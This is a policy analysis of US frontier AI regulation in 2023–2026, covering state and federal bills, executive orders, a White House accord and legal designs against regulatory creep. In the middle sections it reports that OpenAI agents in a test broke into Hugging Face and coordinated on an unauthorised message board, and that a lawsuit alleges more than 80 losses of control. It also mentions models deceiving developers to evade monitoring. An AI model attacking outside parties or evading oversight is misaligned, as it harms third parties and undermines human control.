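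The SAFE AI Act began as an outline, which Rep. Sara Jacobs' office published on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline proposed safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers. The draft would also place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. Its most unusual clause would let officials require limits on how fast a developer's models gain abilities. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

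These proposals demand much more than the state laws do, but they stay close to the original subject, as do even the additions under discussion. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

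The penalties have also risen. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that the June draft covered much the same ground as the state frameworks but allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the states cap fines at $1 million to $3 million. A first violation lasting 30 days could cost $1 million in New York and $30 million under the draft. Defying a FRONTIER emergency order for 30 days could cost $300 million.

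Anthropic's bill shows that a narrow bill need not be strict. Politico published a leaked draft in October. A company spokesperson quoted in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) said the bill would make frontier developers test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a robust security programme. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* shows that its harm thresholds match those in the state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release.

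### Measures that were broad from the start

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, is probably the best-known American measure to combine catastrophic risk with other issues. It required developers to report to the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also told agencies to act on housing discrimination, consumer fraud, the treatment of workers and AI-generated images of child abuse, asked for recommendations on copyright, and launched a pilot of shared computing for researchers. All of these provisions were in the order from the start, so they reflect what the Biden administration wanted rather than the growth of a safety rule over time. The order is still a good example for critics who think AI safety always comes with a long list of other causes.

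Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before it could expand. A proposed rule that would have made the reporting duty quarterly was still unfinished.

Colorado's law of May 2024 started with bias rather than catastrophic risk. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, starting in January 2027, that relies more on telling people about automated decisions. The original duties never took effect, and legislators never added provisions on catastrophic risk.

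Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal deliberately combines many issues. Her office's *A Bill To promote innovation in artificial intelligence and safeguard children* also names creators, communities and censorship in its full title. Her December 2025 outline had already combined plans for catastrophic risk with rules on children's online safety, copyright, political bias and reports of AI layoffs. Safety advocates, record companies and conservative broadcasters can each find provisions in the proposal to support and others to oppose.

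The table shows which versions of these measures address bias, copyright, child safety, consumer protection, labour, whistleblowers and public computing, in addition to catastrophic risk.

| Measure and version | On catastrophic risk | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Reports on the largest models | Bias, copyright, child safety, consumer protection, labour, public computing |
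| SB 1047 (California), February 2024 | Precautions, shutdown, new regulator | Whistleblowers, public computing |
| SB 1047, August 2024, vetoed | The same with weaker enforcement | Whistleblowers, public computing |
| Colorado law, 2024 | None | Bias, consumer protection |
| Colorado law, 2026 version | None | The same, with lighter duties |
| SB 53 (California), early 2025 | Only as a subject for whistleblowers | Whistleblowers, public computing |
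| SB 53, July 2025 | Safety plans, incident reports, later audits | Whistleblowers, public computing |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | The same without audits | Whistleblowers, public computing |
| RAISE Act (New York), March 2025 | Safety plans, release ban | Whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | Safety plans, release ban | None |
| RAISE Act, amended 2026 | Safety plans, no release ban | None |
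| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Federal evaluation before release | Labour, as a risk to study |
| Blackburn proposal, 2025–26 | Plans for managing risk | Bias, copyright, child safety, consumer protection, labour |
| HB 286 (Utah), both January 2026 versions | Safety plans, incident reports | Child safety, whistleblowers |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, outside verification | Consumer protection, labour, whistleblowers, public computing |
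| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same plus emergency orders | None |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Testing, outside evaluation, security | None in the company's summary |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | Evaluation, power to block models | None that Hashim and colleagues mention |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Licence before release | None that Hashim and colleagues mention |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Government testing, standards, liability, limits on pace | None that Hashim and colleagues mention |

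Where a bill has several versions, the last column either stays the same or gets shorter, while the middle column sometimes gets longer and sometimes shorter. If these bills have a ratchet, it is more likely in how much they demand of frontier developers than in how many subjects they cover.

The sample is small and includes only bills prominent enough to attract attention. It also provides almost no evidence about whether these laws expand after enactment, because California's took effect only in January 2026 and New York's has not yet taken effect.

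### Does it matter whether the rules are in one law?

Critics of AI regulation can fairly reply that a company has to obey every law that applies to it, however narrow each one is. A developer with a popular chatbot in California must publish a safety framework under one law, protect users of companion chatbots under another and describe its training data under a third. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a federal statute drafted by the policy analyst Dean Ball, follows this logic. It would require transparency from frontier developers, but pair this with a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a "patchwork of precautionary AI regulations".

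Complying with several separate laws can cost more than complying with one broad law. If thieves copied a model's weights, its developer would have 15 days to tell California and, once the RAISE Act applies, 72 hours to tell New York. Utah's bill would have required another report, and FRONTIER one more to a federal official. Each defines the incident slightly differently, so lawyers would have to check every definition.

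Advocates of narrow bills reply that legislators can judge each law separately, and can amend or repeal one without disturbing the rest. Colorado, for example, could rewrite its bias law without reopening an argument about bioweapons. But because Executive Order 14110 covered several subjects, Trump's revocation ended the reporting duty for large models along with the provisions on housing and workers, regardless of what anyone thought of each.

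Separating the provisions into different bills also affects which ones pass, and therefore the total burden. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 40 want only a safety rule, 20 want only a copyright rule, 20 want both and 20 want neither. As separate bills, safety passes with 60 votes and copyright fails with 40. A single bill containing both passes if 31 of the 60 members who want only one rule accept the rule they dislike to get the one they want. The copyright rule then becomes law although most members oppose it.

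But narrow bills may pass more easily. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that a House subcommittee advanced over a dozen bills on online harms to children that month, and that many of the narrower ones had bipartisan support while the broad frameworks divided the parties. If ten small bills pass where one large bill would have failed, companies end up with more rules. Critics are therefore right to watch the total, though advocates are correct that an increase doesn't show that any safety law caused the others.

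To show that, critics would need evidence that one law made the next easier to write. There is a little such evidence in Utah. Fiefia's child protection plan applied to "large frontier developers", a category that drafters had invented for catastrophic risk, along with a revenue threshold, reporting deadlines and a scale of fines, so he could add a duty about children in a few pages. That resembles Volokh's cost-lowering slope. But every other state that copied California could use the same category, and New York used it without adding a subject.

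## Are AI rules tightening because of precaution or because of new evidence?

Most of the tightening since April 2026 followed new evidence that AI models could break into computer systems. The first rules, in 2023 and 2024, were more precautionary. The loosening in between began with a change of president, not with evidence that AI was safer than people had feared.

Rules should get stricter when a risk becomes clearer, so telling a precautionary ratchet from ordinary learning requires knowing what people had found out before each change.

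### Rules and evidence since 2023

The table lists rule changes alongside incidents and capability findings relevant to catastrophic risk. It includes voluntary commitments and a lawsuit because these can also change what companies do, but it leaves out bills that have not passed.

| Date | Rules and commitments | Incidents and findings |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | – | Bing Chat threatens users; GPT-4 passes professional exams |
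| July–September 2023 | Tighter: 15 companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | – |
| October–November 2023 | Tighter: Biden's executive order; British and American safety institutes | – |
| 2024 | Tighter: the EU adopts the AI Act | OpenAI rates a model's weapons risk as medium for the first time |
| January 2025 | Looser: Trump revokes Biden's order | DeepSeek's success, which is evidence of competition |
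| May–July 2025 | Looser: Trump's AI Action Plan | Anthropic cannot rule out that a new model would help novices make weapons |
| September–December 2025 | Tighter: frontier AI laws in California and New York. Looser: a federal order against state AI laws | Anthropic reports that state-backed hackers used Claude |
| April 2026 | – | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Tighter: order on voluntary testing; export controls on two Anthropic models. Looser: the controls end | A government review of the two models |
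| July 2026 | Looser: the EU delays its high-risk duties | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Tighter: the EU starts enforcing its rules for general-purpose models | METR reports on the break-in |
| September 2026 | Tighter: White House accord with six companies | More break-ins during tests come to light |
| November 2026 | Tighter in practice: California sues OpenAI | The suit alleges more than 80 losses of control |
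| December 2026 | Tighter: deadlines for auditors and safety teams | – |

Governments were especially active in making AI rules in late 2023, although no AI model had come close to causing a catastrophe. GPT-4 had shown that models were improving quickly, and officials acted on what later models might do. That was precaution but not yet a ratchet, because a ratchet expands existing rules and most of these were first rules.

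In 2025 the evidence became more worrying while federal policy loosened. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model in May, and in November it reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. The White House continued to oppose new rules, and only the states tightened theirs. California's law grew out of an expert report that Governor Newsom had commissioned before either of Anthropic's announcements.

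### What people learned in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, including those of banks and hospitals. The company based this decision on its own finding about what the model could do. It gave up sales as a result, which makes its concern more credible, though a reputation for building powerful models is also good for business.

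People had known since April that a model could be a dangerous tool for a criminal, and the July incident showed that agents could also attack an outside company when nobody had told them to. OpenAI agents taking part in a test broke into Hugging Face, a real company, over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI along with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

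Even so, the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and depended on the company for access. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations to trace such behaviour to its causes, such as particular training runs, and check whether the developer's remedy addresses them. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months. Casper and colleagues argued that companies control much of the evidence about AI risk, and the break-in supports their argument. It became public because a second company was the victim, but outsiders could study its causes only with OpenAI's consent.

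### From deregulation to a White House accord

In January 2025, days after cancelling Biden's AI order, Trump signed an order revoking policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" (Federal Register, 2025). That July he released a plan that Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes as a roadmap for winning the "AI race". He signed three orders with it, on "woke" AI, data-centre permits and technology exports. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the administration was still proposing to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

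CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reports that concern about the AI model Mythos prompted the order Trump signed on 2 June. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, supports this explanation. It directs agencies to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to use the results to decide which models the testing programme covers. It does not direct them to test for biological weapons or loss of control. If officials had just been looking for a reason to regulate AI, they would probably have included more risks.

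However, officials did not respond in proportion to the evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed order was narrower than the May draft. Nothing reassuring had happened between the two versions, but industry had lobbied, and companies had asked for a review window of only 14 days.

Trump's executive order expanded government testing of AI models that was already under way. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the government already had testing agreements with major developers, under a process that began in the Biden years. Trump had kept the testers when he cancelled Biden's order, which made it easier to expand testing when he wanted to. Two other law firms make the new order sound like a sharper break than it was. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* calls it the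 first to give the federal government a role in actively assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI, and Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but stresses the institutions it builds.

On 12 June, ten days after ruling out mandatory licences, the administration imposed a stricter measure on a single company by barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company said it had to switch both models off for every customer. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June.

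Thierer thinks politics explains the episode better than safety does. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he says the administration's priority seemed to have become "taking down Anthropic". His explanation has some merit, since Anthropic's chief executive had annoyed the White House by calling for slower development. But *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government also managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. Executives told Politico that this improvised oversight was worse than anything Biden had proposed, and they asked for formal rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted that a White House without a procedure would improvise one, though they expected a cyberattack to prompt this.

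Before the Hugging Face break-in, the June order had already given agencies 60 days to design the voluntary testing programme. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials reviewed the result with four companies on 3 and 4 August. The timing of that review therefore does not show that the programme was a response to the break-in.

The White House accord did respond to the break-ins, somewhat reluctantly. On 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Four days later, he and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of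 AI safety failures so far. The accord asks each company for "four layers" of checks, including outside reviews and supervision by independent board members. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord had no dates, but the White House published several on 3 December, after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The promises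 remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Sacks and Poynton could reasonably see a pattern. The government asked for voluntary access in June and voluntary audits in September, and in December it got the companies to set a date for hiring the auditors. But Sacks did not object to the accord, and he praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei called the accord only "a start".

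The same thing had happened once before. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to Biden. Some of these involved outside oversight, though O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that nobody had specified who would do the auditing. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". In October, Biden's executive order made some reporting compulsory. So voluntary promises did lead to mandatory rules, as critics fear, but the next president cancelled those rules. As of December 2026, the federal government asks companies for more promises than it did under Biden, but it no longer has a general requirement for developers to report on their largest models.

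### California uses an old law

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) explains that the case relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also accuses the company of withholding information from his investigation. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also says every major laboratory has had the same problem.

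The suit follows the evidence closely. If Bonta wins, developers in California will effectively have a duty to contain their models during tests, without any new legislation. Regulation would then have expanded in practice, as it did under ALARA, but with an incident to justify it.

The fines may matter less than the precedent. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 or so alleged losses of control as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, though. Bonta also wants compensation for people who lost money and an order to change the company's practices.

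### Ratchet or learning?

Federal policy under Trump has not followed the pattern of a pure ratchet, in which rules tighten in quiet periods as well as after incidents. By early December 2026 he had been in office for about 23 months, and all four federal steps toward stricter oversight of frontier models came in the last eight: the June order, the export controls, the accord and the deadlines. If their timing had nothing to do with the evidence, each would have had an 8 in 23 chance of falling in those eight months, and the chance of all four doing so would have been about 1.5 percent.

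That figure overstates the case because it treats the four steps as independent. The deadlines carried out the accord, and officials may have imposed the export controls for reasons connected with the June order. Counting two independent steps instead of four raises the chance to about 12 percent. The timing is therefore decent evidence against a pure ratchet, but far from proof.

If regulators were learning from evidence, they should tighten rules after bad news and loosen them after good news. The tightening in 2026 fits this pattern fairly well, but there is little support for the idea that good news leads to loosening. Trump's election led to the revocation of Biden's order, and the EU delayed its high-risk duties because standards were late. The best example of loosening after reassurance is the end of the export controls. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*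 (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted them after reviewing the security concerns. But the outcome would look much the same whether officials had found the models safe, won concessions from Anthropic or merely noticed that the ban was hurting American customers.

Learning from evidence also doesn't explain why federal rules shrank in 2025 while evidence of danger grew. Who held office seems to have determined the range of regulation the government would consider, and evidence then moved policy within that range. Even after a summer of break-ins, this administration asked only for promises. In October, ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) still described the administration's approach as hands-off.

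### Had someone already written the plans?

Sceptics reply that legislators learn nothing from incidents and only use them to pass plans they already had. If they are right, proposals made after July 2026 should closely resemble earlier ones, whatever the break-in revealed.

| Measure | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 | Would it address the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 2023 commitments; June 2026 federal draft | White House accord | Partly, if auditors examine testing |
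| Licence before release | Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework | MONITOR Act | Only indirectly, since the break-in happened during a test |
| Power to block dangerous models | Release ban in New York's original bill | All three federal proposals | Only if it covers models in testing |
| Containment of models | Partly in SB 53, whose safety plans cover internal use | Proposed addition to the FRONTIER Act | Yes |
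| Government evaluators inside companies | No close equivalent in the earlier bills | SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, if they watch the tests |
| Limits on the pace of progress | A 2023 open letter calling for a pause | SAFE AI Act draft | Indirectly, by allowing more time for safeguards |

The sceptics are right about much of this. Audits, licences and power over releases all predate the break-in, and so does the basic federal framework. In June, before the break-in, the law firm Pillsbury was describing the bipartisan draft and the frontier laws of California and New York. The draft was so long that work on it had probably begun before Anthropic restricted Mythos in April. The later wish to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act suggests that its original text did not address containment directly.

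An old plan may still be a good response to new evidence. If a council rejects sprinklers as unnecessary and the town hall then burns down, the fire is a good reason to install them, even though the idea came first. Using the fire to justify a ban on street parking would be opportunistic. By this standard, containment rules and evaluators who watch tests are reasonable responses to what happened at OpenAI. Requiring a licence before release needs a separate justification, such as the hacking ability that Mythos showed in April.

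The sceptics' theory also requires the proposals to pass. By early December, more than four months after the break-in, Congress had not passed any of the three federal ones. For now, the incidents have made stricter bills easier to propose, which is a much weaker effect than getting them passed.

### Public demand

Politicians may also be responding to voters, who were worried about AI well before 2026. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025. In a 2024 Pew survey, 58 percent were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent were more worried that it would go too far. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. However,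 the question did not name any particular rule, and few people would tell a pollster that they opposed safety.

Public concern rose sharply just before the burst of activity in late 2023 and could help explain it. It cannot explain why federal policy then reversed, because opinion barely changed between 2023 and 2025. Demand for regulation seems to be a fairly constant pressure that politicians can ignore until an incident draws attention to it. These surveys all predate the break-ins, which may have increased that pressure. If so, public demand would be one way that evidence changed the rules.

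### Will the new measures outlast the alarm?

Higgs argues that governments gain power suddenly in a crisis and later give back only some of it. June to December 2026 looks like the sudden gain. It is impossible to say whether governments will keep some of that power, partly because the alarm has not ended. Companies were still disclosing incidents in the autumn, and Congress was still considering stricter bills. The export controls are the only emergency measure that has ended, and they ended completely. That counts slightly against Higgs, but an 18-day ban on two models is a very small crisis measure.

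His test also requires an earlier trend for comparison, and AI policy does not have a usable one because the result depends on which years are used. The federal government's role in December 2026 is smaller than the trend of 2023 and 2024 would have predicted, since that trend pointed to binding rules by now, but much larger than the trend of 2025 would have predicted.

More time will help less than one might hope. Suppose that no AI agent breaks into anything between 2027 and 2030, and that companies are still hiring outside auditors in 2030. Critics would call the audits a leftover from the panic of 2026, while supporters would say the audits had prevented break-ins. To decide between them, someone would need to compare audited companies with similar ones that had no auditors.

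## Which legal designs stop a frontier AI law from spreading?

Legislators can make a frontier AI law harder to expand, but they can't stop a later legislature from expanding it. The most useful designs list the harms a law covers and require a public vote to add more. Sunset clauses are less useful because legislators usually renew expiring laws, and regulatory budgets suit governments with many old rules to cut. A federal ceiling on state laws leaves federal regulators free to demand more.

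### Closed definitions of harm

A closed definition lists every kind of harm that a law covers, so officials must return to the legislature to act against any other kind. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a risk as catastrophic only if a frontier model could play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of property damage, through a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

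A hiring model that discriminates against a million applicants falls outside this definition, and no agency can add it. The list has not changed so far, but the law has been in force for less than a year. The law's numbers were easier to change than the subjects it covers. Legislators lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 while considering the bill, according to analyses by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law also requires courts to interpret it "liberally", which is hard to reconcile with a closed list.

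A closed definition limits which harms a law covers but doesn't limit how much care it demands. SB 53 makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, which must explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If those practices become stricter, regulators may come to expect stricter frameworks without a new vote, much as happened under ALARA. Unlike ALARA, SB 53 openly allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

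The drawback of a closed list is that it can miss serious events. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and there is no sign that it did $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it under SB 53 only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. California's attorney general instead sued under more general laws, which filled part of the gap, but only after the event.

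### Triggers, and who can change them

A law's trigger determines which companies or models it covers. The fullest duties in California's SB 53 apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Only the legislature can change these figures, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover it. Its review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. In the EU, the Commission can itself change the compute threshold, which makes it easier to adjust the threshold as the number of models covered changes, but also easier to widen the law.

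*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI companies instead of particular models. Training compute was a reasonable stand-in for danger while bigger training runs were the main way to improve a model. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better when it spent more computing power on each question. The much smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the training-compute threshold in California's SB 1047, yet it could beat many leading models at maths and coding.

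Compute is also hard to count. A regulator has to decide whether to include failed training runs or the compute used to produce synthetic training data, and two states with the same threshold might decide differently. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, but a developer could then escape regulation by not looking for them.

The proposal's sample wording covers a company that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on advanced AI research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a process failure can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

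A spending trigger should need changing less often than a compute trigger. If the cost of training a model with 10^26 FLOP fell from $100 million to $10 million, a trigger based only on compute would start to cover small startups, but the $1 billion trigger would not. However, a spending trigger limits only who the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to consider a company's risky activities as a whole, including how it guards secrets and watches for disloyal staff, which makes a closed definition of harm more necessary.

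Legislators can also raise such a trigger, as Congress did for banks. In 2010 it applied stricter federal supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had lobbied for a higher threshold and held about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023. Whether the old rules would have saved it is disputed.

Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already treat related firms as one. A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to it.

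### Sunset clauses and mandatory reviews

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators vote to keep it. California's usual wording is that a section "shall remain in effect only until" a certain date, "and as of that date is repealed". SB 53 has no such clause for its safety duties.

Legislators usually renew laws that are due to expire. Congress has renewed the FDA's user fees every time since 1992. Of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 that were due to expire, Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. The federal ban on assault weapons, however, ended on schedule in 2004. These are famous cases, so they don't give a reliable rate of renewal.

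State sunset laws provide a broader test. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and within a few years about three dozen states had one. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept its law and has abolished or merged more than 80 agencies since 1977, but has renewed most of those it reviewed.

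Renewal can also make a law grow, because legislators attach other provisions to a bill that has to pass. The 2007 law that renewed the FDA's user fees also gave the agency power to order new studies of approved drugs. The 1997 renewal loosened the rules by allowing approval based on one trial. A sunset clause therefore creates a regular opportunity to either expand or loosen a law.

Utah's 2024 law on disclosing the use of AI was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators extended it to July 2027 but narrowed it in the same session. Licensed professionals no longer have to volunteer that a customer is dealing with AI unless the conversation is high-risk.

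The main drawback of a sunset clause is that protection can end because legislators are deadlocked, not because they think it unnecessary. Companies may also put off spending on compliance as the date approaches. A mandatory review like California's avoids both problems, but legislators can ignore its findings.

### Cost tests for new demands

The NRC's backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits the changes the agency can demand at nuclear plants it has already approved. The 1985 version required the NRC to show that a change would bring "a substantial increase in the overall protection" of public health, safety or security, and that this justified the cost. A court struck the rule down in 1987 because it seemed to let the NRC weigh costs even when setting the minimum level of safety, which the law calls "adequate protection". The 1988 replacement exempts changes needed to meet that minimum.

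It is hard to tell from the number of new requirements whether the rule slowed them. By 1985 companies had nearly finished building the current generation of plants, and the NRC had already issued most of its demands following the Three Mile Island accident. The number could therefore have fallen without the rule.

The NRC's backfit rule seems to have discouraged a costly addition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster without preventing urgent action. In 2012 the agency ordered plants to buy portable emergency equipment and ordered some to improve their vents, treating both as necessary for adequate protection. It exempted a third order, for instruments in fuel pools, from the rule. But when its staff recommended expensive filters for the vents, the estimated benefits did not cover the cost unless the staff included factors they could not quantify. The commissioners did not require the filters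 and ended work on the proposal in 2015.

But the backfit rule could do little about the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC has to justify only its formal demands, so it has nothing to justify when an operator installs extra shielding to please inspectors.

A similar test would be hard to apply to AI. Suppose a new testing duty would cost developers $50 million a year and might prevent a disaster that would do $100 billion in damage. The duty would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of disaster by more than 1 in 2,000. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so the result would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

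Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could challenge an emergency order at a fast hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify it, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). These orders would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. That would make it harder for a White House to improvise, as this one did in June.

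### Regulatory budgets

A regulatory budget caps the number or cost of rules, so officials have to remove old ones to make room for new ones. In 2001 British Columbia decided to cut its "regulatory requirements" by a third. It counted each "action or step that must be taken" to get a service or run a business, and each piece of information people had to supply, including requirements set in policies and forms. The Mercatus Center reports that the province met its target and then held the total steady by removing one requirement for each it added.

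Mercatus also credits the policy with helping one of Canada's slowest-growing provinces become one of its fastest, while safety and environmental quality stayed high. But British Columbia exports a lot of raw materials, and their prices rose sharply in the same decade. There is better evidence that the budget kept the number of rules down than that it caused the growth.

Trump's 2017 order on regulation required that for each new rule "at least two prior regulations be identified for elimination". It applied only to "significant" rules, about 8 percent of new ones, and agencies could not repeal rules that Congress had required. New regulation slowed sharply, but Shapiro argues in *The Impossibility of Legislative Regulatory Reform* that Trump's appointees would have written few rules with or without the order. A proper test would require the order to bind an administration that wanted to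 regulate, but Biden repealed it on his first day in office. Trump issued a ten-for-one order in 2025.

Ohio made its own two-for-one rule harder to undo by passing it as a statute in 2019. But Shapiro and a colleague had earlier found that a state's rulemaking procedures had little relationship to how much it regulated.

A regulatory budget would suit a new AI regulator badly, because the regulator would have no old rules to repeal. Other agencies could repeal some of theirs to make room, but then the safety of AI models would depend on how many unrelated rules the government could do without. Counting requirements would also have the same flaw as restriction counts, which can give a trivial form a higher score than a ban.

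### Single-subject rules

California's constitution requires that "a statute shall embrace but one subject, which shall be expressed in its title". New York's equivalent covers only private and local bills, so it did not apply to the RAISE Act. The US Constitution sets no such rule for Congress. The House generally requires amendments to concern the same subject as the bill, but it can waive this requirement, and the Senate has no general rule like it.

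These rules seem to be a weak defence against laws accumulating extra provisions. If they were a strong one, California should have the narrowest laws, but its SB 53 combines safety frameworks with whistleblower protection and public computing. New York removed the whistleblower provisions from its bill without any constitutional pressure, and Congress produced both a 269-page draft and the much narrower FRONTIER Act under one set of rules.

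California's courts allow a bill to combine provisions if they are reasonably related to a common theme. "Artificial intelligence" might be a broad enough theme to include bias and copyright. The courts sometimes enforce this requirement, as in 1987, when the state's supreme court ruled against a bill whose sections had little in common except a connection with the budget.

A stricter single-subject rule would give judges more power over policy. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen studied single-subject challenges to ballot initiatives in five states. In the states that enforced the rule aggressively, judges upheld about 83 percent of the initiatives they were likely to favor, given their party, and about 42 percent of those they were likely to oppose. In the states with restrained enforcement, party affiliation mattered little. A strict rule can also prevent useful bargains, such as pairing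 a safety duty with money for research.

### Preemption as a ceiling

Federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed (a floor) or bar them from going further (a ceiling). SB 53 sets a limited ceiling on local governments by overriding any rules they have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reports, which reduces duplication but doesn't prevent new legislation.

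The federal campaign for a ceiling on state AI laws revived in November 2025, when Trump called for one national standard. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes his complaint about "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The following month, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to DC Journal, the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and directed the commerce secretary to identify conflicting laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that passed them.

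An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organisation, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order. The White House has also used political pressure to discourage Republican allies in Florida and Utah from pursuing AI legislation, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

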